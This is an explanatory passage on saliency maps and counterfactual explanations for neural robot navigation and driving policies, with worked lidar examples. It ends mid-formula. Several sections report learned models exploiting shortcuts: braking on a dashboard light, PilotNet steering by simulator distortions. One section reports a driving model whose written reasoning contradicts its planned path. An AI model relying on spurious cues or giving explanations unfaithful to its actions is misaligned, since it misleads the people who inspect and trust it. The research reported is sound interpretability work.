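# Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations for learned robot navigation policies

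## Learned navigation policies and what an explanation of one decision must do

A robot's navigation policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into an action, such as a speed, a turning rate or a point to head for. For a long time, engineers wrote this function by hand. In many recent robots and cars it is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training. A policy can have anywhere from tens of thousands to billions of these weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the robot braked.

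Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a network's output after the fact. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of actions, or one action in one situation. Someone who asks why a robot stopped in a doorway wants an explanation of one action, and engineers have two main ways to give it. A saliency map gives each input element a score meant to show how much it mattered to one output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input or course of events under which the policy would have acted differently.

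### Inputs and outputs

The simplest learned policies work from lidar, a sensor that sends out laser beams in many directions. Each lidar reading is the distance to the nearest surface along one beam. Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017), in *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that took just ten readings and the position of a target, and put out steering commands without any map. Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Imitation*, write the general form as

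u = π(y, g; θ)

where y stands for the sensor readings, g for the target's position relative to the robot, θ for the weights, and u for the two commands, forward speed and turning rate.

Their laser delivered 1,080 readings per scan. They split these into 36 groups of 30 and passed on only the shortest reading in each group, because an earlier network that extracted features from the scan itself tended to overfit to the shapes of the training obstacles. This step is common, and the policy in *EIDA* (2026) receives 30 such minimums. In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also take the minimum per sector, but they first convert each reading into a distance from the robot's outline, since a long robot can scrape a wall even when its sensor is well away from it.

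An explanation of such a policy has to account for this step, because at most 36 of Pfeiffer's 1,080 readings reach the network at any instant, and lengthening any of the others has no effect. An explanation that spreads importance evenly across the face of a wall is therefore wrong about this robot, whatever the network computes.

Policies that follow language take far more input. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that takes a written instruction and images from a single ordinary camera. Every two seconds it outputs a waypoint, which consists of a pixel in the current image, a distance to move and a heading to take on arrival. When the destination is out of view, the model omits the pixel, and when the task is done, it outputs a stop signal. A second, much smaller network turns the waypoint into a short path ten times a second, and a controller turns that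 path into motor commands.

### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores the results. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Wang and colleagues give 10 points for reaching the goal, subtract 10 for a collision, and otherwise give 2 points per metre of progress. On one consumer graphics card, their fastest learner took an average of 17 to 33 seconds, depending on the robot, to first reach a 100% success rate in training.

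de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, use a more detailed reward for a policy with 15 lidar minimums and a goal position as input. Besides the large terms for arrival and collision (plus and minus 20), it contains small penalties for jerky motion, for elapsed time, and for every step on which the nearest obstacle is less than 0.4 metres away.

Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations. A human or algorithmic expert steers the robot, and training adjusts θ to bring the network's action in each recorded situation as close as possible to the expert's. This is quick, but the network learns only from situations the expert got into. A small error at deployment can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where the next error is likely to be larger. Many systems therefore combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Pfeiffer and colleagues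 found that starting with imitation matched plain reinforcement learning in a fifth of the training time. *Robostral Navigate* trains first on about 2.4 million simulated trajectories, then by reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the imitation-trained model could not reliably complete.

Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation learning specifies which inputs the policy should use. Reinforcement learning scores the policy on outcomes and imitation learning scores it on agreement with the expert, so the policy can learn to depend on its input in any way that scores well.

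### End-to-end policies and systems with separate parts

An end-to-end policy is a single trained function that maps sensor data to actions. The older design uses separate modules to find objects, plan a path around them, and control the wheels. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the trade-off between the two. Separate modules make a fault easy to trace, but errors in one feed into the next and accumulate. A single network avoids those hand-made interfaces and optimizes everything for the final task, but it has no readable parts.

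If a car with separate perception and planning modules drives into a parked van, an engineer can check the list of detected objects. If the van is missing from the list, perception failed; otherwise the fault is in a later module, probably planning. A pure end-to-end policy keeps no such list, which makes it harder to tell what an explanation of the policy describes. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, point out that with a neural driving system it is often unclear whether an explanation method is explaining the perception, the reasoning or the decision.

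The designs overlap more than their names suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many systems under that label keep much of their learned internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which the company trains its model as a whole, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards single networks, while a Waymo vice president says that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios also notes that Waymo has a long head start to defend. For explanation, the important difference is how many intermediate results an engineer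 can inspect. Even in *Robostral Navigate*, which learns nearly everything, "why did it stop?" could be a question about the waypoint model, the path network or the motor controller.

### A robot with three beams

A policy small enough to check by hand is useful here. A robot reads three forward lidar beams. Let m be the shortest of the three readings, in metres. The policy sets the speed, in metres per second, to

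speed = min(1, max(0, m − 0.5))

If every surface is at least 1.5 metres away, the robot drives at its top speed of 1. As the nearest surface gets closer, the speed falls linearly, reaching zero at half a metre. Now a box ahead has stopped the robot. The readings are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 metres, so the smallest reading, m, is 0.3, m − 0.5 is −0.2, and the speed is 0.

Because this rule is hand-written, the true dependence is known, and anyone can check a method's answer against it. The rule is also close to practice, since many real policies receive only the shortest reading per sector. The case is awkward, however, because each of the three beams would be enough on its own to hold the robot still. Clearing the first beam completely raises m only to 0.35, which leaves the speed at zero.

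### Three questions inside one "why"

"Why did it stop?" can be a request for what the output depended on. For the three-beam robot the answer is the shortest reading, compared with a threshold of half a metre. Saliency maps address this question. Each score in a map is an attribution, the number that a method assigns to one input element. De Heuvel and colleagues, for instance, took the gradient of the speed command, meaning the rate at which the speed changes as each lidar reading changes, and made the corresponding furniture glow in a virtual-reality headset. (On the stopped three-beam robot, as it happens, that gradient is zero for every beam.)

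The same words can also be a question about what would have changed the output, which counterfactuals answer. The three-beam robot would have moved if all three readings had been above 0.5. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) describes a trained policy that seemed to prefer left turns. It turned left when a box was 2.5 metres straight ahead, and the researchers generated 100 altered scans meant to make it turn right. In all 100, the only obstacles were on the left. So the policy turned left by default, and only an obstacle on the left would change that. Zablocki and colleagues describe saliency as answering a "where" question and counterfactuals as answering a "what" question.

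Another question is why training made the policy depend on a particular input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. It scores well on recorded data, where the light and braking occur together, but fails on the road, where the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

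A faithful saliency map of this network would highlight the light, and a counterfactual would show that switching the light off makes the network release the brake. Both explanations would be correct and valuable, but neither would show that the network learned this dependence because the light and braking coincided in the demonstrations.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that showed the same effect in a realistic driving game. A network with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one without, yet collided almost twice as often when it drove. *MOON* (2026) mentions a related finding that a policy given its own speed as input can learn that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. A robot that stays still with a box in front of it may therefore be responding to its own lack of speed rather than to the box. *Robostral Navigate*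 guards against such shortcuts during training by hiding the correct past actions from the model, which would otherwise rely on them heavily.

Answering questions about training requires tools that analyze the training data. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the policy's expected success would change if training gave each demonstration slightly more or less weight. It does this without retraining, using the gradients and curvature of the training loss and a set of trial runs. This is also a counterfactual calculation, but it varies the training set, whereas counterfactual explanations of a single navigation decision vary the scene or the sensor input and leave the trained policy unchanged.

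### Faithfulness and plausibility

An answer to any of these questions can be wrong and still convince people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Their terms were written for language software but are used much more widely. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. Faithfulness, for a navigation policy, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the policy's output depends on. They argue that human judges measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because that would require already knowing how the model worked, and a person who knew that would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network loses something and will mislead on some inputs, so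 it is useful to establish how far to trust it for a given model and kind of input.

A driving model's written explanation can contradict the path it plans. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, which takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning as text, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In simulation, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to sitting across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path became 0.41 metres longer.

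A call to stop in the reasoning text had almost no bearing on how far the car planned to drive, although a passenger reading "stop for the vehicle ahead" would think it a good account of what the car was about to do. Turning the vehicle also changes the camera image, so this test cannot isolate the text, and Cercola and colleagues treat it as supporting evidence. In a cleaner test on 120 recorded driving clips, they changed one input at a time and measured how far the plan moved. Swapping the reasoning text shifted the plan along the road less than any other change they tried. Removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted it by far the most, roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways motion, so an explanation that pointed to the camera image could be fairly faithful about this model's steering but badly unfaithful about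 its speed.

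## Gradient saliency maps of a speed or steering command

To make a gradient map of a navigation decision, an engineer picks one number from the policy's output, such as the forward speed, and computes its derivative, or rate of change, with respect to every element of the input. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. Training also uses backward passes, but to adjust the weights, which stay fixed here. The engineer then displays the derivatives as an image using a colour scale.

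Write F(x) for the chosen output when the input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The plain gradient gives element i the attribution

gᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied gradient saliency maps to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that near any given image, the network's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the derivatives as weights. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore changes the score a lot. For colour images, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel.

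For a robot, the derivatives have a physical unit, such as metres per second of speed for each metre of lidar reading. The three-beam robot's speed is min(1, max(0, m − 0.5)), where m is the shortest reading. If the readings are 0.9, 0.95 and 2 metres, it drives at 0.4 metres per second and the gradient is (1, 0, 0). The plain gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Lengthening the first reading by one centimetre raises the speed by one centimetre per second, as the gradient predicts, but lengthening it by a metre raises the speed by only 0.05 metres per second, because the second reading is then the shortest.

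The map also depends on which output the engineer differentiates. A policy that outputs a speed and a turning rate has a gradient map for each at every instant, and the two maps can differ. If the policy instead chooses from a list of actions, the engineer can differentiate either an action's probability or the raw score behind it. The probability of "turn left" can rise because its own score rose or because the scores of the alternatives fell, and a map of the probability mixes the two effects. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

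### Why the stopped robot has a blank map

When the box is back in front of the robot, the readings are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 metres and the speed is zero. Slightly changing any one reading leaves the speed at zero, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0) and the saliency map is empty, even though the box made the robot stop.

A near-zero gradient correctly shows that no small change to the input would have changed the command, but it doesn't explain why the robot stopped. This problem is usually called saturation. The input lies where the function is flat, so the derivative is zero or close to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, yet the derivative at x = 2 is zero. They argue that any attribution method should satisfy a condition they call sensitivity. If an input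 differs from the baseline in only one element and the outputs differ, that element must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this condition in their example because it gives x a score of zero at x = 2.

The gradient of a trained network is seldom exactly zero, but it can be very small. Many policies pass their commands through a squashing function such as tanh to keep the speed within limits, and the derivatives become tiny near those limits. This problem is therefore worst at full speed and at a standstill, which are often the states that need explaining after an incident.

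For the three-beam rule, an easy fix is to differentiate m − 0.5 before the cut-off is applied, which gives (1, 0, 0) even when the robot is stopped. An engineer who has the network's code can likewise differentiate the input to the final squashing function, but this only avoids flatness in the last step. Inactive units in the middle of the network also block the gradient, and there may be thousands of them.

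### Multiplying by the input, and averaging over noise

Gradient times input scores each element as

xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This is meant instead to measure how much each element contributed to the total, and it does so exactly for a network that is a weighted sum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that for other networks the scores need not add up to any particular quantity. With beam readings of 0.9, 0.95 and 2 metres, the three-beam robot gets scores of (0.9, 0, 0), which sum to 0.9, although its speed is only 0.4.

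Multiplying the gradient by the input has a worse effect with lidar, because it dims the obstacles closest to the robot unless the policy takes in closeness instead of distance. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that an input of zero can never show up on such a map. If black is encoded as zero, the map will never highlight a black ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. In a lidar scan, the values near zero are the nearest surfaces, so a surface at 0.2 metres gets one fifteenth of the score of a surface at 3 metres with the same gradient.

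Smilkov and colleagues were themselves after something else, the speckle that makes plain gradient maps hard to read. They took two images that a person could not tell apart and followed the derivatives at one pixel from the first image to the second. The derivatives swung sharply along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SGᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

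SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an input, which measures how sensitive the output is on average near that input. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20% of the input's range gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The maps were judged by eye, and the paper acknowledges that the speckle in unsmoothed maps might accurately describe what the network does.

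SmoothGrad works fairly well on the slowed three-beam robot. With σ = 0.3 metres, a tenth of the 3-metre range, the scores are about (0.46, 0.39, 0). Adding noise gives a score to the second surface, which the plain gradient ignored even though it is only 5 centimetres behind the first. For the stopped robot, the scores shrink to about (0.011, 0.010, 0.009). Only about 3 in 100 noisy copies have all three readings beyond half a metre, so a run of 50 copies will contain only one or two with a nonzero gradient.

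A third of those copies also contain at least one negative distance, which no lidar can return. *AdaptGrad* (2024) raises the same objection for images: SmoothGrad samples values outside the valid range, and these add noise of their own, as much as 12.6% by its measure. Sarpong and Commey also show that, unless absolute values are taken before averaging, the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, not of the network the robot was running.

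### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets round saturation by leaving the flat region. It starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The saliency map now shows how much each element contributed to the difference between the outputs at these two points.

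The baseline is open space, with all three readings at 3 metres. The robot drives at 1 metre per second there and stands still at the box, so the difference to explain is −1. Along the line, the first reading is 3 − 2.7α and is always the shortest. The speed changes only while that reading is between 1.5 and 0.5 metres, which is when α is between 0.556 and 0.926. The derivative for the first beam is 1 over this stretch and 0 elsewhere, so its integral is 0.370. Multiplying by 0.3 − 3 = −2.7 gives −1. The other two beams get 0 because they are never the shortest, so the result is (−1, 0, 0).

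In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value. Here, 20 equal steps give −0.945 and 100 give −0.999. The error is easy to notice because exact integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In this example, the exact attributions add up to −1 metre per second, which is the speed the robot lost relative to open space.

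The result then depends on the baseline, which many implementations set to zero by default. For a lidar policy, a reading of zero means that a surface is right against the sensor, and the three-beam robot does not move in that situation either. Its speed is zero at every point between this baseline and the actual readings, so integrated gradients return (0, 0, 0), the same blank map that the method was supposed to fix.

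| Method | Slowed robot (0.9, 0.95, 2.0 m) | Stopped robot (0.3, 0.35, 0.4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 m | 0.46, 0.39, 0 | 0.011, 0.010, 0.009 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 3 m | −0.6, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 m | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

For the slowed robot, changing the baseline reverses the sign of the reading's effect. A surface at 0.9 metres lowers the robot's speed by 0.6 metres per second compared with open space, but raises it by 0.4 compared with a surface touching the sensor. Both figures are correct, but if one map colours the first red and another colours the second green, and neither states its baseline, their readers will draw opposite conclusions about the same obstacle.

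Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and at which the output is close to zero. A black image meets both conditions for an object classifier. For a speed command the conditions conflict, because the natural baseline without obstacles is open space, where the robot drives fastest. Open space seems the better choice for explaining a stop, as long as the reader knows that the scores measure reductions from full speed. A baseline also needs a value for the goal. If the engineer keeps the goal unchanged in the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and so is the goal's attribution, however much the goal influenced the policy.

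Camera images have a similar problem. With a black baseline, a black van gets a score near zero because its pixels hardly differ from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe alternatives such as a blurred copy of the image or an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. They also point out that the straight line from baseline to input can pass through off-distribution inputs, where training has not constrained the gradients.

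The straight line is one of many possible paths. Suppose the third reading moves first, from 3 metres to 0.4, and the other two readings move after it. The robot has already stopped by the time they do, so the third beam gets the whole −1. Completeness still holds, because the total depends only on the end points. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike.

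Even so, (−1, 0, 0) is an odd explanation, because it assigns the whole effect to the first beam when any one of the three would have kept the robot still. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a very similar case, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could change, split it evenly. They call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". An engineer can't rely on these scores to show which obstacles to move out of the robot's way.

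### Grad-CAM and signed commands

Camera policies have tens of thousands of inputs or more, and a single pixel rarely means anything. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for image classifiers, works on coarser units. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns the picture into a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that shows where some learned pattern occurs. Call the maps in the last convolutional layer Aᵏ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z cells of each map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

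wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM shows roughly where in the image the patterns that raise F are located. For two common classifiers, its grid is 14 by 14 cells, which the program stretches over the photograph. That may be enough to pick out a car, but it is hardly enough to separate a kerb from the lane marking beside it. A small lidar policy made only of fully connected layers has no such grid, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

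F can be any output that has a derivative, so a motor command can replace the class score. However, Grad-CAM sets negative values in the map to zero, which can hide the cause of a command. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because negative regions probably belong to other classes. In a map of forward speed, negative regions are those that lower the speed, so a pedestrian who makes a car slow down disappears and the open road remains. Similarly, if positive steering means left, the standard map of a right turn shows only what was pushing the robot left. This can be fixed by also computing the map for −F, or by keeping the negative values and showing the two signs in different colours.

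*Habitat 2.0* (2021), which presents a simulator for household robots, applies Grad-CAM to a policy that picks up objects. The policy outputs three displacements and a grab command. The paper averages the separate maps for the three displacements, so the result cannot show which direction of movement a region influenced. The maps tended to highlight the joints of the robot's own arm, which *Habitat 2.0* suggests is because the policy had learned to track the arm, but it cautions that drawing inferences from saliency maps is "fraught with a host of problems".

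### From a derivative to glowing furniture

Most people see only the picture made from the derivatives. De Heuvel and colleagues describe each step from the derivatives to the picture for the virtual-reality display that makes furniture glow. Their policy takes 15 lidar minimums, computed from 360 rays with a range of 6 metres, and the distance and direction of the goal. Three hidden layers turn these 17 numbers into a forward speed and a turning rate. They chose the plain gradient because it is simple and has no settings to tune.

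They differentiated only the forward speed, saying that explaining both commands and their interaction was beyond the study's scope. A chair that makes the robot swerve without slowing down can therefore stay dark on the map. They also left the goal out of the display. Its gradients were closer to zero than those of the lidar readings, and they concluded that the policy relies mainly on lidar. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the gradient for the goal's direction is in speed per radian and the lidar gradients are in speed per metre, so which is larger depends on how the inputs are scaled.

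Next they discarded the sign of each gradient. A positive gradient on a lidar reading means that the robot would go faster with more room, and a negative one means that it would go faster with less. Most of their scores were near zero or positive, as one would hope for a robot that slows down near obstacles. The rare negative scores are more worrying because they would mean that the robot speeds up as something gets closer. Without the sign, the saliency map highlights that object in the same way as one the robot is properly slowing down for.

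Then they rescaled the scores separately for each moment:

gᵢ* = (|gᵢ| − min|g|) / (max|g| − min|g|)

Rescaling always sets the strongest score in the scan to 1 and the weakest to 0. Suppose a nearly saturated policy with three readings has gradients of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0. These become 1, 0.5 and 0, as would gradients of 2, 1 and 0, so the object with the highest score looks equally bright whether the robot is responding strongly to it or hardly at all. Subtracting the minimum also turns gradients of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 into 1, 0 and 0, so two readings that matter almost as much as the first appear not to matter. For the stopped three-beam robot, the formula is zero divided by zero.

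Each moment's map is scaled separately, so a viewer cannot tell from the display whether a table mattered more when the robot braked than it did two seconds earlier. For image saliency maps, Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at the 99th percentile, because a few very large gradients can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Like separate scaling, capping makes the map easier to read but removes information about the size of the gradients.

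Finally, each object received the highest score among the rays that hit it. A long cabinet that spans three sectors with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 gets the same outline as a thin post that scores 0.9, and the picture does not show which end of the cabinet mattered. Large objects also have more chances to receive a high score.

These steps are reasonable for a display meant for people with no robotics training. But an engineer investigating a failure would want to undo nearly all of them, which is possible only if the log contains the raw signed gradients for both the speed and steering commands.

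### What the 24-person study measured

De Heuvel and colleagues tested the display on 24 people. Each person watched 48 scenes, 12 in each of four conditions: with the glow, with the lidar beams drawn in, with both, and with neither. The robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed on for another second. The participant then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

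The score was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 when every pair is in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Participants averaged 0.52 with the glow and 0.42 without it, a statistically significant difference. Five objects make ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, participants put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with the glow and 7.1 without it. They were evidently good at guessing, and many said they went by how close an object was to the robot's path or how big it was.

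However, the "right order" came from the attribution scores. Participants' rankings were judged by how closely they matched the map, which was in front of them half the time. The study therefore measured whether people can read the map, and found that they can, a little. It did not test whether the map is faithful to the policy. If a bug had filled the display with scores unrelated to the policy, people who could see those scores would still have agreed with them better than people who could not. De Heuvel and colleagues present the result as improved understanding of the robot's decisions, but that follows only if the gradient map is a good account of those decisions.

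The questionnaire results were similar. People rated how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict the robot on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.6 with no display and 5.5 with either the glow or just the lidar beams, which show only what the sensor detects and don't explain the policy's decision. Neither display had a significant effect on trust.

### PilotNet and the camera-driven cars

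The best-known early saliency maps of a vehicle came from PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA trained to steer a car from a single front camera. These maps were computed from the network's activations rather than its gradients, though people often group them with gradient maps. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged all the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one. Starting from the top layer, they enlarged the averaged map to the size of the layer below and multiplied it cell by cell with that layer's average. They repeated this with each product down to the image, then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A region stays bright only if it produced strong activity in every layer.

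*VisualBackProp* (2016) introduced the technique and reports that it needs less computation than running the network itself, which mattered on the car computers of the time. The maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings, the bottoms of parked cars and the edge of the grass on unmarked roads, but not the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk.

Bojarski and colleagues tested their saliency maps on 200 images by shifting the bright regions sideways, leaving the rest in place, and recording the change in steering. The change was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image, and much larger than when they shifted only the background. This is evidence that the highlighted regions affect steering, but the researchers had first expanded those regions by 30 pixels. A later report from the group gives the size of PilotNet's early input as 209 by 65 pixels. If they expanded the regions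 at that resolution, the regions may have covered much of the image, and the test would provide little evidence about the fine detail that makes the maps so persuasive.

A deeper limitation is that the calculation does not use the steering command. Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), who trained an electric wheelchair to drive from camera images, point out in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* that the method ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the visual features into a command. By 2020 PilotNet was producing seven trajectories at once, for staying in lane, changing lanes and taking exits. The map came from the convolutional layers, which all seven trajectories shared, so it was the same for a left exit and a right one.

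Kobayashi and Enomoto's fix extends the calculation back through the fully connected layers, but keeps only the strongest 10% of connections and treats them as equal. Their revised maps highlighted the stop sign that the wheelchair had learned to stop at. They took this as support for the method because the driver would look there too, which is an argument from plausibility.

NVIDIA showed the maps on a monitor in its test cars and recommended visualisation as a way to find hidden bugs. But the most instructive bug in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) was found from the networks' behaviour in simulation. In mid-2019, new versions of the network kept improving in a simulator built from recorded video but became less stable on the road. Networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator whenever the human driver in the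 recording had changed lanes. The simulator warps recorded images to show the view from a shifted car, and the networks had learned to steer by the distortions.

The group confirmed this by recording the same highway twice, once with the human driving on the left of the lane and once on the right, and checking whether the network's path in the simulator shifted with the human's. On a scale where 100% means following the human exactly, affected networks often scored above 50%, while networks retrained on hand-labelled lane centres scored below 5%. A saliency map would probably have been little help, because some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see, and they could fall on the same lane edges and lamp posts that an unaffected network might use.

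Researchers have since applied true gradient maps to many learned policies, although *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that saliency maps in reinforcement learning have served mainly as an exploratory tool. One reason is that the maps can be hard to read. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) reports that plain gradient maps of game-playing and driving policies were noisy and, in some comparisons, hard to tell apart. Its solution is to train a second policy that imitates the first while keeping its gradients concentrated on relevant features. The resulting maps are much cleaner, but they describe the second policy, so they are at best indirect evidence about a crash that happened while the original policy was driving.

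Integrated gradients have been applied to production-scale driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026) describes a model from the carmaker XPeng that takes four successive frames from seven cameras and plans the next six seconds as 72 points. Its engineers used integrated gradients to compare a full version of the model with one that compresses the camera images. The compressed version's average and end-point trajectory errors were all within 1.2% of the full version's, but the engineers compared the attribution maps by eye.

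## Maps from masking, Shapley values and attention

Masking measures the effect of a large change to the input, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a very small one. The engineer replaces part of the input with something uninformative, runs the policy again and records how much the output changes. This needs no access to the weights, so it also works on a policy that the engineer can run but not inspect.

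For lidar, the natural replacement for a masked reading is open space. When the three-beam robot is driving at 0.4 metres per second with readings of 0.9, 0.95 and 2 metres, setting the first reading to 3 metres raises the speed to 0.45. Scoring each beam as the actual speed minus the masked speed gives (−0.05, 0, 0). The first score is small because the second surface is only 5 centimetres further away than the first.

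For the stopped robot, with readings of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 metres, masking gives (0, 0, 0), the same blank map as the gradient. Masking makes a large change, but it changes only one reading at a time, so the other two beams stay blocked and the robot stays stopped.

Masking all three beams together, which in effect removes the box, raises the speed from 0 to 1. Whether the map shows the box therefore depends on which beams the engineer masks as a group. This choice matters even more when the policy receives only the shortest reading per sector, because masking that reading alone usually makes a neighbouring beam on the same surface the minimum.

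### Blurring patches of an image

Camera images have no obvious equivalent of open space. A grey square hides what was there, but it also adds edges and a colour that the scene did not contain. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred small patches instead. Their policies played Atari video games from greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels. The altered frame is

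Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a soft round spot centred on pixel (i, j), with values between 0 and 1. The result is blurred at the spot and unchanged elsewhere. The score of that location is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where π gives the raw scores of all the actions, before the network converts them to probabilities. The researchers moved the spot in steps of 5 pixels, which comes to 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

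They also tested the method on policies they had deliberately made dependent on a known cue. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's move. Control networks got random hints. The researchers could not distinguish the two groups by their play alone, but the saliency maps of the networks given real hints clearly highlighted the hint pixels. This is good evidence that blurring can expose a shortcut like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example, at least when the shortcut occupies one small area of the image.

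The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control network was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

The maps also helped the researchers investigate why some policies performed badly. For several networks that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, the maps did not highlight the ghosts the networks were supposed to avoid, so the researchers checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught. In the racing game Enduro, the map for a weak policy highlighted distant mountains but not the car the policy was about to hit. Greydanus and colleagues presume that the policy was navigating by the mountains, but they did not test this.

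Blurring hardly changes a region of uniform colour, so the side of a plain white lorry can score near zero while its outline scores highly. Smoothing lidar readings from a flat wall likewise barely changes them. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that blurring does not fully remove an input, because the altered image still depends on the pixels that were meant to be removed.

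### Isolating effects on the chosen action

The blur score adds up changes over all the actions, so it can highlight something that had little to do with the action the robot took. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, propose a correction they call SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution". It works with the values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. Let â be the chosen action and s′ the situation after masking. SARFA first converts the values into shares that sum to 1:

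P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The drop in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures how specifically the masked item supported that action. SARFA then leaves out â, computes the shares of the remaining actions before and after masking, and measures how much they differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. The final score combines the two:

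K = 1 / (1 + D)

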